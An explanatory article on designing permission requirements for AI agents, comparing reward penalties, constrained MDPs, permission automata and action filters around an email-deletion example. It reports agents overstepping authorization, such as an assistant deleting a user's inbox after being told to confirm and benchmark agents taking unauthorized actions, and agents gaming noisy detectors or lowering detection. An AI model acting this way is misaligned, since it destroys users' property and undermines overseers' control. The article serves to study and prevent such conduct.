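# Permission requirements for AI agents: reward penalties versus hard constraints

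## What does it mean for an agent to need permission?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, running code, and buying things. The person will want to approve some of these actions before they happen, usually because they are hard to undo or affect something that belongs to the person. The agent needs permission for such actions. Permission is a grant from the person that lets the agent take a stated action. The person can refuse the grant or revoke it later, and it may expire. An agent that takes such an action without a valid grant commits a breach.

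Designers can guard against breaches of a permission requirement by penalizing them in the reward the agent learns from, limiting how often they may happen, or blocking the action until the agent has permission. Which works best depends on how strongly training pushes the agent towards reward and how well the designer has written the rule. A small example can show most of the differences.

An agent that tidies a mailbox may be free to read, sort and label messages but have to ask the user before it deletes any. A similar arrangement failed in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and it deleted her inbox anyway. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her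 computer. She had first tried the agent on a small test mailbox, but her whole inbox was too large for the instructions she had used in the test. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and ask when they should have just done the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that in 4.2% of the failures the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked a needless question. Because these are complaints, the ratio probably reflects what annoys people more than how often each mistake occurs.

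### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an agent that learns from reward is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. For the mailbox, the parts are these:

- $S$ is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in. A state might simply list the messages now in the mailbox.
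- $A$ is the set of actions: label a message, ask the user, delete, stop.
- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The user's answer comes in here, since from the agent's side it is a matter of chance.
- $r(s,a)$ is the reward, a number the agent collects for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The mailbox task is so short that it can be 1, meaning no discount.

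An agent chooses its actions using a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected total reward.

The designer conveys goals to the agent through the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 at every time step. The designer never tells the agent to find the shortest path, but that path loses the fewest points. But if the reward for the mailbox task measures only how tidy the mailbox is, the user's permission does not affect which policy scores best, however much the designer cares about it.

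### What makes permission valid

Consent, the usual word for permission in law and philosophy, can make an act permissible without changing the act itself. As Hurd puts it in *The Logic of Consent*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, consent turns trespasses into dinner parties. But saying "yes" is not always enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act under a certain description of it, and valid consent is informed, voluntary and given by someone able to decide. Philosophers still debate how informed and how free the person must be, and which acts the consent covers, according to Dougherty's *Consent* (2021).

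*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal record of consent that an agent can check. In this model, an agent $R$, the receiver, needs consent from $G$, the giver, when $R$ intends an action that requires or affects a resource under $G$'s sovereignty, meaning something over which $G$ has legal or moral rights. An action is a pair $\langle p, r \rangle$ of an effect $p$ and a resource $r$ (here a thing, not a reward). When an agent deletes a user's newsletters, the effect is that the newsletters are gone, and the resource is the user's mail. The agent would need no consent to label its own notes, because they are not the user's.

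The record itself, a "consent instance", is a tuple

$$\langle G, R, N, g_R, t \rangle$$

where $t$ is the action, $g_R$ is the goal that the receiver has stated for it, and $N$ is the set of norms on which the two sides agree. $N$ normally holds at least two things. One is an authorisation $\langle G, R, c, \langle p, r \rangle \rangle$, which lets $R$ perform the action while a condition $c$ holds. The other is a commitment by $R$ that the stated goal will come about once the action has had its effect. The condition has the form $c = c_{det} \wedge \neg c_{exp}$: something must already be true for the authorisation to be active, and something else must not yet have happened.

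Suppose the user tells the agent that it can delete the newsletters once it has backed them up, but not after Friday. Then $c_{det}$ is "a backup exists" and $c_{exp}$ is "Friday has passed". The agent commits a breach if it deletes the newsletters before making the backup or after Friday. Permission has to come before the act, so a user who finds the messages gone and says "fine" has forgiven the agent but did not permit the deletion.

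Permission also has to cover the specific act. Apeiron and colleagues tie each consent to one agent, one action, one goal and one set of norms, and a change to any of these makes it a new consent. Their running example is Facebook's early photo-tagging feature, which allegedly stored users' biometric data without consent. In their reconstruction, the user authorises Facebook to scan an uploaded photo to suggest a tag. That authorisation does not include storing biometric data, so storing it remains prohibited. By the same reasoning, permission to delete newsletters does not extend to receipts. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar record for robots, which adds a list of explicit exclusions and a flag, off by default, for whether the agent may pass its permission on to another agent.

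The requirement that permission be informed is harder to write down. Singh's criteria in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) include that the giver's beliefs are true and complete and that the receiver does not mislead the giver. If the agent asks to delete "200 old messages" and leaves out that thirty of them are tax receipts, the user's yes fails the first criterion and perhaps the second. Apeiron and colleagues capture only part of this requirement, by having the agent state its goal. They allow the stated goal to differ from the real one so that their model can represent insincere agents. But the record holds only the stated goal, so a false one can be detected only afterwards, if at all, when the promised result fails to appear.

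*Consent under GDPR* (2026), guidance from the European Data Protection Board on EU privacy law, sets a fuller test for consent to the use of personal data. People must get clear information beforehand, including that they may withdraw consent, and must take a clear affirmative step. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. These rules do not cover everything an email agent might do, but they are a fair guide to what a permission request should contain.

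The last condition is that the user can revoke the grant. A grant does not lapse because the user stops thinking about it. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a parent who lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep, in which case the consent still holds. Consent ends when a stated expiry condition is met or when one side withdraws by some visible act. The EDPB adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In practice, revocation works only if the message reaches the agent. Yue's attempts from her phone to stop the deletion had no effect, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a delegated workflow, the revocation may not reach every agent involved.

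In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, a consent instance can be in one of seven states. It starts as Negotiating and becomes Active if the two sides agree, or Deferred if they do not. An Active instance can end as Honoured, Violated, Unrealised (it expired before anyone used it) or Renegotiate (one side withdrew). Violated covers more than acting without permission. An agent with permission to scan a photo breaks its commitment if it scans the photo but never suggests the tag. Apeiron and colleagues work through nine cases based on the Facebook incident, and they say the main things still missing are integration into a working system and studies with users.

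### The same mailbox, with and without permission

Suppose the email agent runs twice on the same mailbox. In the first run, it asks whether it may delete forty newsletters, the user says yes, and it deletes them. In the second, it deletes the same forty without asking, though the user would have said yes. The two mailboxes end up identical, but the agent had permission only in the first run.

Apeiron and colleagues make a visible act a necessary part of consent, so the second run lacked consent even though the user got what they wanted. If unspoken willingness were enough, nobody could check whether consent existed, and an agent could always defend itself by guessing at what the user was thinking. There is also a practical reason to require a visible act. The agent in the second run did not know what the user would answer, and the same conduct on another day would have destroyed messages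 that the user wanted to keep.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with such a case. A user asks only for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives some and deletes others, all of them unimportant. The paper's benchmark of 286 tasks scores separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took an action the user had not authorized. The test environment did not block unauthorized actions, because being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to. Of 6,327 runs in which agents completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) also included an unauthorized action. More than a third of the overstepping occurred on tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so checking only for such harm would have missed it. The true rate may be higher, because the benchmark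 counts only the unauthorized actions its designers listed for each task.

In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. If the state lists only the messages in the mailbox, the agents in the two runs are in the same state at the moment of deletion and take the same action. Every reward function therefore gives them the same reward for it. A designer can penalize deleting without permission only if the state also includes some record of the user's answer. A small state machine called a permission automaton keeps that record.

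### The email example in numbers

To compare designs, suppose the agent makes one decision about one batch of messages. Deleting the batch adds 10 to the task reward whether or not the user agrees, because the task reward measures only tidiness. Asking subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. The user agrees with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4. In the basic version, the user understands the request, the agent reads the answer correctly, and the agent cannot change these probabilities.

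The cost of asking represents the user's time and attention. It is small compared with the value of the deletion, but it should not be zero. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues that asking for explicit consent at every decision would probably fail, as cookie banners did, because people get into the habit of clicking the requests away.

Four policies matter:

| Policy | If the user is willing | If the user is unwilling | Breach? |
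|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | Deletes, no grant | Deletes, no grant | Always |
| Ask and delete regardless | Deletes with a grant | Deletes after a refusal | When the user refuses |
| Ask and obey | Deletes with a grant | Leaves the messages | Never |
| Do nothing | Leaves the messages | Leaves the messages | Never |

The designer wants "ask and obey". "Do nothing" also causes no breaches, but it leaves the mailbox as it was, so a low breach count alone does not make a good agent. "Ask and delete regardless" is easy to overlook in testing because it behaves exactly like "ask and obey" until the user first refuses. A policy may also choose its actions by chance, so an agent can mix these policies, for instance by asking only some of the time.

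### Where the rule can sit

The task reward pays 10 for a deletion with or without a grant, so the designer has to put the permission rule somewhere else or change the reward. Research on safe reinforcement learning offers several places. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) names penalties in the reward, constraints on the policy and shielding among the common approaches, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise treats cost budgets and hard constraints as additions to plain reward maximization. For the email agent there are four options:

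- In the reward, the designer subtracts a fixed amount for each breach that the system detects (a penalty encoding).
- With a budget on breaches, the designer counts breaches as a separate cost and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while the expected count stays within a stated limit (a constrained MDP).
- In the set of available actions, the designer leaves out "delete" until the user has granted permission, so that the agent has no such action to choose.
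- With an outside check, a separate component (an action filter) inspects each action before it runs and can block it or, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes, put a safe action in its place, whatever method trained the agent.

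## How can a rule depend on whether permission was given?

A reward computed only from the mailbox gives a permitted deletion and a breach the same value, as the two runs on the same mailbox showed. A penalty for breaches must also depend on earlier events, in this case whether permission was given. Researchers call a reward that depends on earlier events non-Markovian.

The agent, like the reward, needs a record of whether permission was given. Suppose the designer works out the penalty correctly from a full log, but the agent still observes only the mailbox. The mailbox holds the same forty newsletters before the agent asks, after a yes, and after a no, so a policy that depends only on the mailbox has to treat all three moments alike. It can delete, do nothing, keep asking, or pick among these at random, but it cannot ask and then follow the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian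 Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee on request. Without a memory of the request, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make.

The solution is to add the missing history to the state. The coffee robot needs one extra variable recording whether it has an unserved order. According to the same paper, this is possible in all but pathological cases. The email agent likewise needs only a record of its request's status, not the whole conversation.

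### The permission automaton

The permission automaton has four states: Absent, Requested, Granted and Refused. Each automaton covers one stated action, here the deletion of one batch of messages. It starts in Absent, and five kinds of event can move it:

- A request moves it from Absent or Refused to Requested.
- A grant moves it to Granted from any other state, since the user may give permission without being asked.
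- A refusal moves it from Requested to Refused.
- A revocation moves it from Granted to Absent. A "no" that arrives while a grant is in force counts as a revocation.
- Expiry moves it from Granted to Absent when the time limit passes, and from Requested to Absent if the user never answers.

In all other cases the state stays the same. Deleting the batch is a breach in every state except Granted.

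Two states, Granted and everything else, would be enough to detect breaches. The other states are kept separate because the agent should ask in Absent, wait in Requested and leave the messages alone in Refused. Deletion does not change the automaton's state, so a grant lasts until it expires or the user revokes it. To make each grant work only once, the designer can add deletion as a sixth event that moves the automaton from Granted back to Absent.

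In words, the rule is that every deletion must follow a grant, with no revocation or expiry since. Temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic, can state this exactly. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* describes a version with two operators about the past. "Previously", written $\ominus$, refers to the step before. "Since", written $\mathsf{S}$, joins two conditions: $f_1 \,\mathsf{S}\, f_2$ means that $f_2$ was true at some point and $f_1$ has been true at every step after it. The permission rule then requires, at every step,

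$$\text{delete} \rightarrow \ominus\big(\neg(\text{revoke} \lor \text{expire})\ \mathsf{S}\ \text{grant}\big).$$

The part in the large brackets is true exactly when the automaton is in the Granted state. Because of "previously", a grant that arrives after the deletion does not count. The rule applies to each message separately. If the user revokes permission after the agent has deleted 25 of the 40 newsletters, those 25 deletions were permitted and any further deletion is a breach.

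### Joining the automaton to the MDP

The automaton takes events as input, so user messages like "sure, go ahead" must be converted into events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$, which takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs the set of events that just occurred. For the email agent, the state $s$ must therefore include the user's latest message as well as the mailbox, but it can leave out the user's earlier messages.

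The next step is to combine the two models into one, called their product. A state of the product is a pair $(s,u)$, where $u$ is the state of the automaton. If $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function, then until the task ends

$$P'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the product, the mailbox and the user behave as before, and the automaton updates its state $u$ in response to what happens. The reward can now depend on $u$, so the product is an ordinary MDP and we can use any standard learning algorithm on it. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem with its history-dependent reward.

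The idea is older than reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that a state with the right amount of history is hard to design by hand. Their algorithm takes rewards written in temporal logic and automatically builds an equivalent MDP.

The product can get large because each permission automaton multiplies the number of states by four. With a separate automaton for each of ten batches, the number of states is multiplied by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

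Here is one run that includes a revocation:

| Step | What happens | Event | Automaton afterwards | Would deleting next be a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent finds forty newsletters | None | Absent | Yes |
| 1 | The agent asks to delete them | Request | Requested | Yes |
| 2 | The user says yes | Grant | Granted | No |
| 3 | The agent makes a backup | None | Granted | No |
| 4 | The user writes "wait, keep them" | Revocation | Absent | Yes |

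The forty newsletters are in the mailbox throughout. The agent has permission to delete them right after step 3, but deleting them after step 4 is a breach, even though the log contains an earlier yes from the user. A simpler record that stored only "the user has said yes" would miss this breach.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that also determines the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$. $U$ is the set of states, $u_0$ the starting state and $F$ a set of terminal states, which may be empty. The function $\delta_u$ gives the next state for each set of events, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward. The designer turns the permission automaton into a reward machine by adding deletion to the events and setting the reward to −1 for a request, 10 for a deletion in Granted, and $10 - c$ for a deletion in any other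 state, where $c$ is the penalty.

A reward machine can only handle histories that a finite automaton can tell apart. It can express "at most three deletions per grant" because a few extra states are enough to track the count. It can't express "never delete more messages in total than the user has approved in total" if the totals have no upper limit.

Reward machines can also make learning faster. Normally, an agent that deletes without permission learns only the reward for deletion in Absent. But because the designer has written the reward machine, the training program can also look up the reward for the same step in each of the other states and give the agent those experiences. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It relies on the world behaving the same way whatever state the reward machine is in. If a user becomes less patient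 after refusing once, the user's patience has to be part of $s$.

In one test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps per 1,000 steps by the end of training. A standard algorithm on the plain product was no better than random after 30 million steps. CRM's advantage was much smaller on a second task, designed so that experience in one automaton state is little help in learning the others. The email task looks more like the first, since deleting a message works the same way with or without permission.

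Another of their speed-ups needs more care with prohibitions. It gives the agent small bonuses for progress through the machine, but it has to treat all terminal states alike, including failures. In an example where a robot must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, the robot therefore gets a bonus of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. The bonuses do not change which policy is best, but they could mislead an agent that has not finished learning.

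### Restraining bolts

A separate component can run the automaton for the agent. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) call this component a restraining bolt. The agent has its own sensors and task reward. The bolt has different sensors, tracks the automata for its rules, and passes the agent their current states along with some extra reward. The agent never receives the facts the bolt uses to determine those states. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards.

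One of their experiments simulated a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The rule was to give each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot could not tell people's ages or remember whom it had served, but the bolt could. With only two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation. An email provider could use the same arrangement by reading the user's replies itself and passing the agent only the state of the permission automaton.

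In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the bolt to social and legal norms and found a problem with rewarding agents for compliance. An agent complies with a rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut it" at every step when no tree is nearby, so if it earns a reward for each compliant step, it has a reason to stay in the game for as long as possible.

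One worked example is a merchant who gathers resources and sells them at a market. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance must be above 103.1 to make obeying the rule better than breaking it, but below 60.0 to make finishing the trip better than standing around, so no value works. Similarly, an email agent that earned a bonus for every step without a breach could gain by never finishing its work on the mailbox.

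Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalize violations instead. Their rules can refer to actions as well as states, as the permission rule does. They treat a permission as an exception that cancels a penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but a permission restored them if the merchant had no wood yet. The trained merchant cut wood exactly once.

Neufeld and colleagues also reset the automaton after each violation. In the original design, an automaton that has detected a violation stays in its final state, so breaking the rule again brings no further penalty. Without the reset, a merchant forced through one dangerous area would not have avoided the next. The permission automaton above does not have this problem, because a breach leaves it in the same state and the next unpermitted deletion also counts as a violation.

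These experiments used a small grid world, and Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by trial and error. In a follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan point out that such tuning makes it hard to rank norms, and that the agent needs retraining whenever a norm changes. They instead make each norm a separate objective. Tulcan (2026) reports in *Built to Behave* that this version can compute the penalties automatically and guarantee maximal adherence to the norms, though maximal adherence still allows violations when norms conflict.

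### The automaton does not enforce the rule

The permission automaton determines whether a deletion would be a breach, but how the system responds is a separate choice. A penalty encoding subtracts $c$ from the reward when the agent deletes outside Granted. A constrained MDP adds one to the breach count, and an action filter, such as a shield, blocks the deletion. All three can use the same automaton and formula.

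So a reward machine solves the memory problem without making the rule a hard constraint. The agent can break the rule even though it is written in temporal logic. De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy the bolt's rules, even after training. The agent in the example run can still delete after the revocation if the reward for deleting exceeds the penalty.

Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used one rule checker, a logic program rather than an automaton, in two of these ways. In one, the checker removed forbidden actions from the agent's options, and if every action broke some norm, it offered the least bad one. In the other, it penalized violations during training. In tests on simple computer games, Neufeld found that both methods worked but had flaws, and that they were best used together.

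The same signal can also be used to count violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent learns two estimates for each action, the expected reward $Q_R$ and the expected number of violations $Q_V$. The agent compares actions on one estimate before the other, instead of adding them together. Suppose the user has refused permission to delete messages, and the agent compares violations first. Deleting the messages has $Q_R = 10$ and $Q_V = 1$, while leaving them has 0 for both, so the agent leaves them. It would do the same if deleting them had $Q_R = 10{,}000$. But this works only if the agent has learned $Q_V$ correctly.

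The choice between a penalty and a hard constraint affects how quickly the automaton has to update. During training, a program can check the log afterwards and subtract a penalty for each breach it finds. A filter needs the automaton's correct state before the deletion runs.

### When the detector is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the labelling function correctly labels what the user said. Suppose it labels 5% of refusals as grants. If the user refuses 40% of the time, an agent that always asks and always obeys the automaton will delete against the user's wishes in 2% of cases ($0.4 \times 0.05$). None of these count as breaches, because the automaton is in Granted each time. A larger penalty, a smaller budget or a stricter filter would not help, since all three depend on the same record. The opposite mistake, missing a grant, is less harmful because the agent usually just has to ask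 again.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies what happens when the detector is unreliable. The simplest approach is to treat the detector's best guess as fact at each step. One wrong label then carries over into later states, just as a false grant would keep the permission automaton in Granted until something ended it. In a driving task, an agent trained this way often ran red lights in reverse, so its forward-facing camera could not see the light. The equivalent for an email agent would be to delete the messages before opening the user's latest reply.

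Using probabilities instead of best guesses does not alone solve the problem. Suppose the user writes "sounds good", perhaps about something else, and the detector gives a 0.3 probability that this is a grant. If the system rereads the message and treats the second reading as new evidence, its probability that permission was granted rises to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. After ten readings it is 0.97, although the user has said nothing more. Li and colleagues found agents exploiting this error. A mining robot dug repeatedly in the same spot to raise its estimate that it had found gold, and a cleaning robot stayed outside the kitchen while its estimate that the chores were done rose.

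Li and colleagues' best method estimates the automaton's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same thing are not independent. It did about as well as an agent with a perfect detector. But it needs training examples labelled with the true state, and they warn that it may do poorly on transitions that rarely occur in the data. Revocations, the events that matter most, are probably rare in most logs of email agents.

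*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. The system keeps a probability for each state of the machine, and learns a new machine when the current one no longer seems to fit what happened. It performed about as well as systems with handwritten machines. A designer can write the permission automaton by hand, so the probabilities are more useful here than the learning. If the system is only 70% sure that the user said yes, the agent can ask again, which lowers its reward by 1.

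### Revocation across several agents

The automaton can also be wrong because a message never reached it. Suppose the email agent hands the deletion to a second agent and passes along the state Granted. When the user then tells the email agent to stop, its automaton moves to Absent, but the second agent's copy stays in Granted, so that agent deletes the newsletters without registering a breach. Consent can even spread from agent to agent indefinitely if its scope isn't clearly defined, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*.

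One solution is to keep a single automaton that every agent must check just before deleting. If an agent cannot reach it, the safe default is to treat permission as Absent. The check slows each deletion a little, and an outage stops the work. Another solution is to let agents keep copies that expire quickly. If a copy lasts five minutes, an agent that misses a revocation can keep deleting for at most five minutes, but long tasks will need frequent renewals. The renewals should come from the central record so that the user doesn't have to approve the same deletion repeatedly.

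Neither solution can undo what an agent did before the revocation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, the first restaurant still has the address. For particularly sensitive actions, the paper suggests asking the user to authenticate rather than just click yes, or putting a hard-coded check around the action while leaving the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible.

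## Can a large enough penalty replace a ban?

A reward-maximizing agent avoids any action whose penalty exceeds the reward it brings, so a large enough penalty for deleting outside Granted should work as well as a ban. It does in the basic email example, where a few lines of arithmetic give the required size. Replacing a ban with a penalty is harder when the designer doesn't know how much reward the agent could gain from a breach, or when some risk of a breach remains whatever the agent does.

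### Three ranges of penalty

We assume for now that the system detects every breach and subtracts a penalty $L$ from the agent's reward. An agent that deletes without asking gains 10 and always loses $L$. An agent that asks and then deletes whatever the answer loses 1 for asking, gains 10, and loses $L$ only when the user refuses, which happens 40% of the time. An agent that asks and obeys loses 1 for asking and gains 10 only when the user agrees, so its expected reward is $-1 + 0.6 \times 10 = 5$ for any $L$.

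| Policy | Expected reward | $L=1$ | $L=5$ | $L=20$ | $L=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | $10 - L$ | 9 | 5 | −10 | −20 |
| Ask and delete regardless | $9 - 0.4L$ | 8.6 | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| Ask and obey | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting without asking beats asking and deleting regardless when $10 - L > 9 - 0.4L$, which means $L < 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. Asking and deleting regardless beats obeying when $9 - 0.4L > 5$, which means $L < 10$. So the best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

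- Below about 1.67, the agent deletes without asking.
- Between about 1.67 and 10, it asks, and then deletes whatever the user answers.
- Above 10, it asks and obeys.

Penalties in the middle range can mislead designers. In this range, the agent asks for permission only because a yes cancels the penalty, and it does the same thing next whatever the answer. A designer who starts with a small penalty and raises it until the agent begins to ask will stop at around 2, where the agent still overrides every refusal.

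If the deletion is worth $b$, asking reduces the reward by $k$, and the user agrees with probability $q$, the two thresholds are $k/q$ and $b$. The upper threshold does not depend on $k$ or $q$ because, once the user has refused, the agent has already lost $k$ and only compares $b - L$ for deleting with 0 for leaving the messages. (If $qb < k$, asking is never worthwhile, and an agent facing a penalty above $b$ does nothing.) A penalty of 20 therefore stops the agent from deleting a batch worth 10 after a refusal, but not a batch worth 50.

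### Breaches that go undetected

Now suppose the system detects a breach only with probability $d$. The agent expects to pay $dL$, so it obeys a refusal only if $dL > b$, or

$$L > \frac{b}{d}.$$

The penalty has to exceed 20 if the system catches half of all breaches, and 200 if it catches one in twenty. The lower threshold rises in the same proportion, to about 33 for one in twenty. At that detection rate, a penalty of 20, twice what was needed under perfect detection, has the same effect as a penalty of 1 applied to every breach, and the agent goes back to deleting without asking.

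The formula treats $d$ as fixed, but an agent can lower $d$ by finding less visible ways to delete. This is a particular problem with strongly optimized agents.

### When a finite penalty provably works

Suppose that, in the single email decision, no breach gains more than a known amount $b_{\max}$, the system detects each breach with at least a known probability $d_{\min}$ above zero, and the agent can tell which deletions would be breaches and avoid them. Then any penalty above $b_{\max}/d_{\min}$ is enough. In longer tasks, $b$ must include everything that a breach makes possible later, and the designer needs some way to bound it.

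*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives such a bound for an agent whose reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. The most the agent can gain from it is $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. A safe action guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the unsafe action is always worse if

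$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

The penalty needed grows quickly with the delay $H$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of about 7 is enough if the unsafe state comes within 20 steps, but about 193 is needed if it can come as late as step 50. Likewise, a penalty for deleting email is a much weaker deterrent if it arrives only when the user notices that the messages are gone.

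*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves the stronger result that any penalty above some finite threshold has exactly the same best policies as the ban, so it reduces task performance no more than the ban does. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment is deterministic, and that failure follows within a bounded time once the agent can no longer avoid it.

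The required penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 only for sitting at the target point, any penalty above zero kept it safe. With a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect reward while already bound to fail. When the satellite instead lost reward for moving fast and using its thruster, the required penalty was 136.

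The email agent likewise needs a penalty above 10, because it receives a task reward of 10 even for a deletion that the user refused. If the designer rewarded only permitted deletions, ignoring a refusal would gain the agent nothing, and any penalty above zero would make obeying the best policy. So it may be better to remove the reward for the breach than to set a penalty that exceeds it. This is easy with one deletion but harder in a long task, where the gain from a breach may come many steps later, as faster progress on something else.

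The required penalty is larger when the environment involves randomness. For such environments, *ROSARL* (2023) defines a threshold, the "Minmax penalty", beyond which the best policy minimizes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. This threshold depends on how long the agent can take to finish and on how much its choices affect whether it ends up in an unsafe state. In one of the paper's tests, a penalty that accounted for only one of these two factors sometimes produced unsafe policies.

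To see why control matters, suppose the user has approved a deletion, but there is a 1% chance that a message the agent has not yet read revokes the permission. Checking for new mail reduces the reward by 1. An agent that checks expects $-1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 8.9$, and an agent that skips the check expects $10 - 0.01L$, so the agent checks only if $L$ is above 110. The threshold was 10 in the earlier case, where the breach was certain. Here, checking lowers the probability of a breach by only one percentage point, so each point of penalty adds only 0.01 to the advantage of checking.

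In optimization, a penalty is called exact if some finite weight gives the same solutions as the constraint. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, look for results of this kind when the limit is on a running total, such as the number of breaches so far. They add the total to the state, much as the permission automaton adds the user's answer, and penalize each run in which the total goes over the limit. They prove that a finite weight $\lambda$ can keep the expected total within a limit above zero. They also bound the expected cost from runs that go over the limit:

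$$\text{expected cost of violating runs} \le \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\lambda},$$

where $\Psi^*$ is the best expected reward with no rule at all and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the best expected reward for a policy that never goes over. For the email agent these are 10 and 5. If the limit is zero breaches, the expected number of breaches is at most $5/L$, or 0.05 when $L$ is 100. This bound shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. The direct calculation does better, since it shows that the agent commits no breaches once $L$ is above 10. But Jiang and colleagues' bound does not require anyone to enumerate the policies, which is impossible in most real tasks.

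These proofs are all about the best policy, which a trained agent may not have found. Massiani and colleagues note that their argument fails when a neural network approximates the values of states, because changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case. They also warn that a very large penalty can make the agent explore poorly, so designers should probably choose the smallest penalty that is large enough.

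### Why an infinite penalty does not help

An infinite penalty would spare the designer from working out the threshold, but any chance of incurring it, however small, would outweigh the value of the deletion. Suppose that even after the agent has checked for new mail, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the user revokes permission just before the deletion runs. With a penalty of 10 million, the expected penalty is 10, which equals the entire value of the deletion. With an infinite penalty, the expected penalty is also infinite, so the agent leaves the newsletters alone even after a clear yes.

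This is consistent with the theorem that larger penalties do no harm, because the theorem assumes a deterministic environment, in which the agent can bring the chance of failure to exactly zero. In environments where no policy can guarantee safety, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the agent worse at its task. An infinite penalty then gives every policy an expected reward of minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Jiang and colleagues' result for an infinite penalty likewise assumes that at least one policy never goes over the limit.

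There is a more general reason why an ordinary reward cannot express an absolute ban. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and prove that a Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can represent those preferences exactly when they meet five conditions:

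- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal prefers one or is indifferent.
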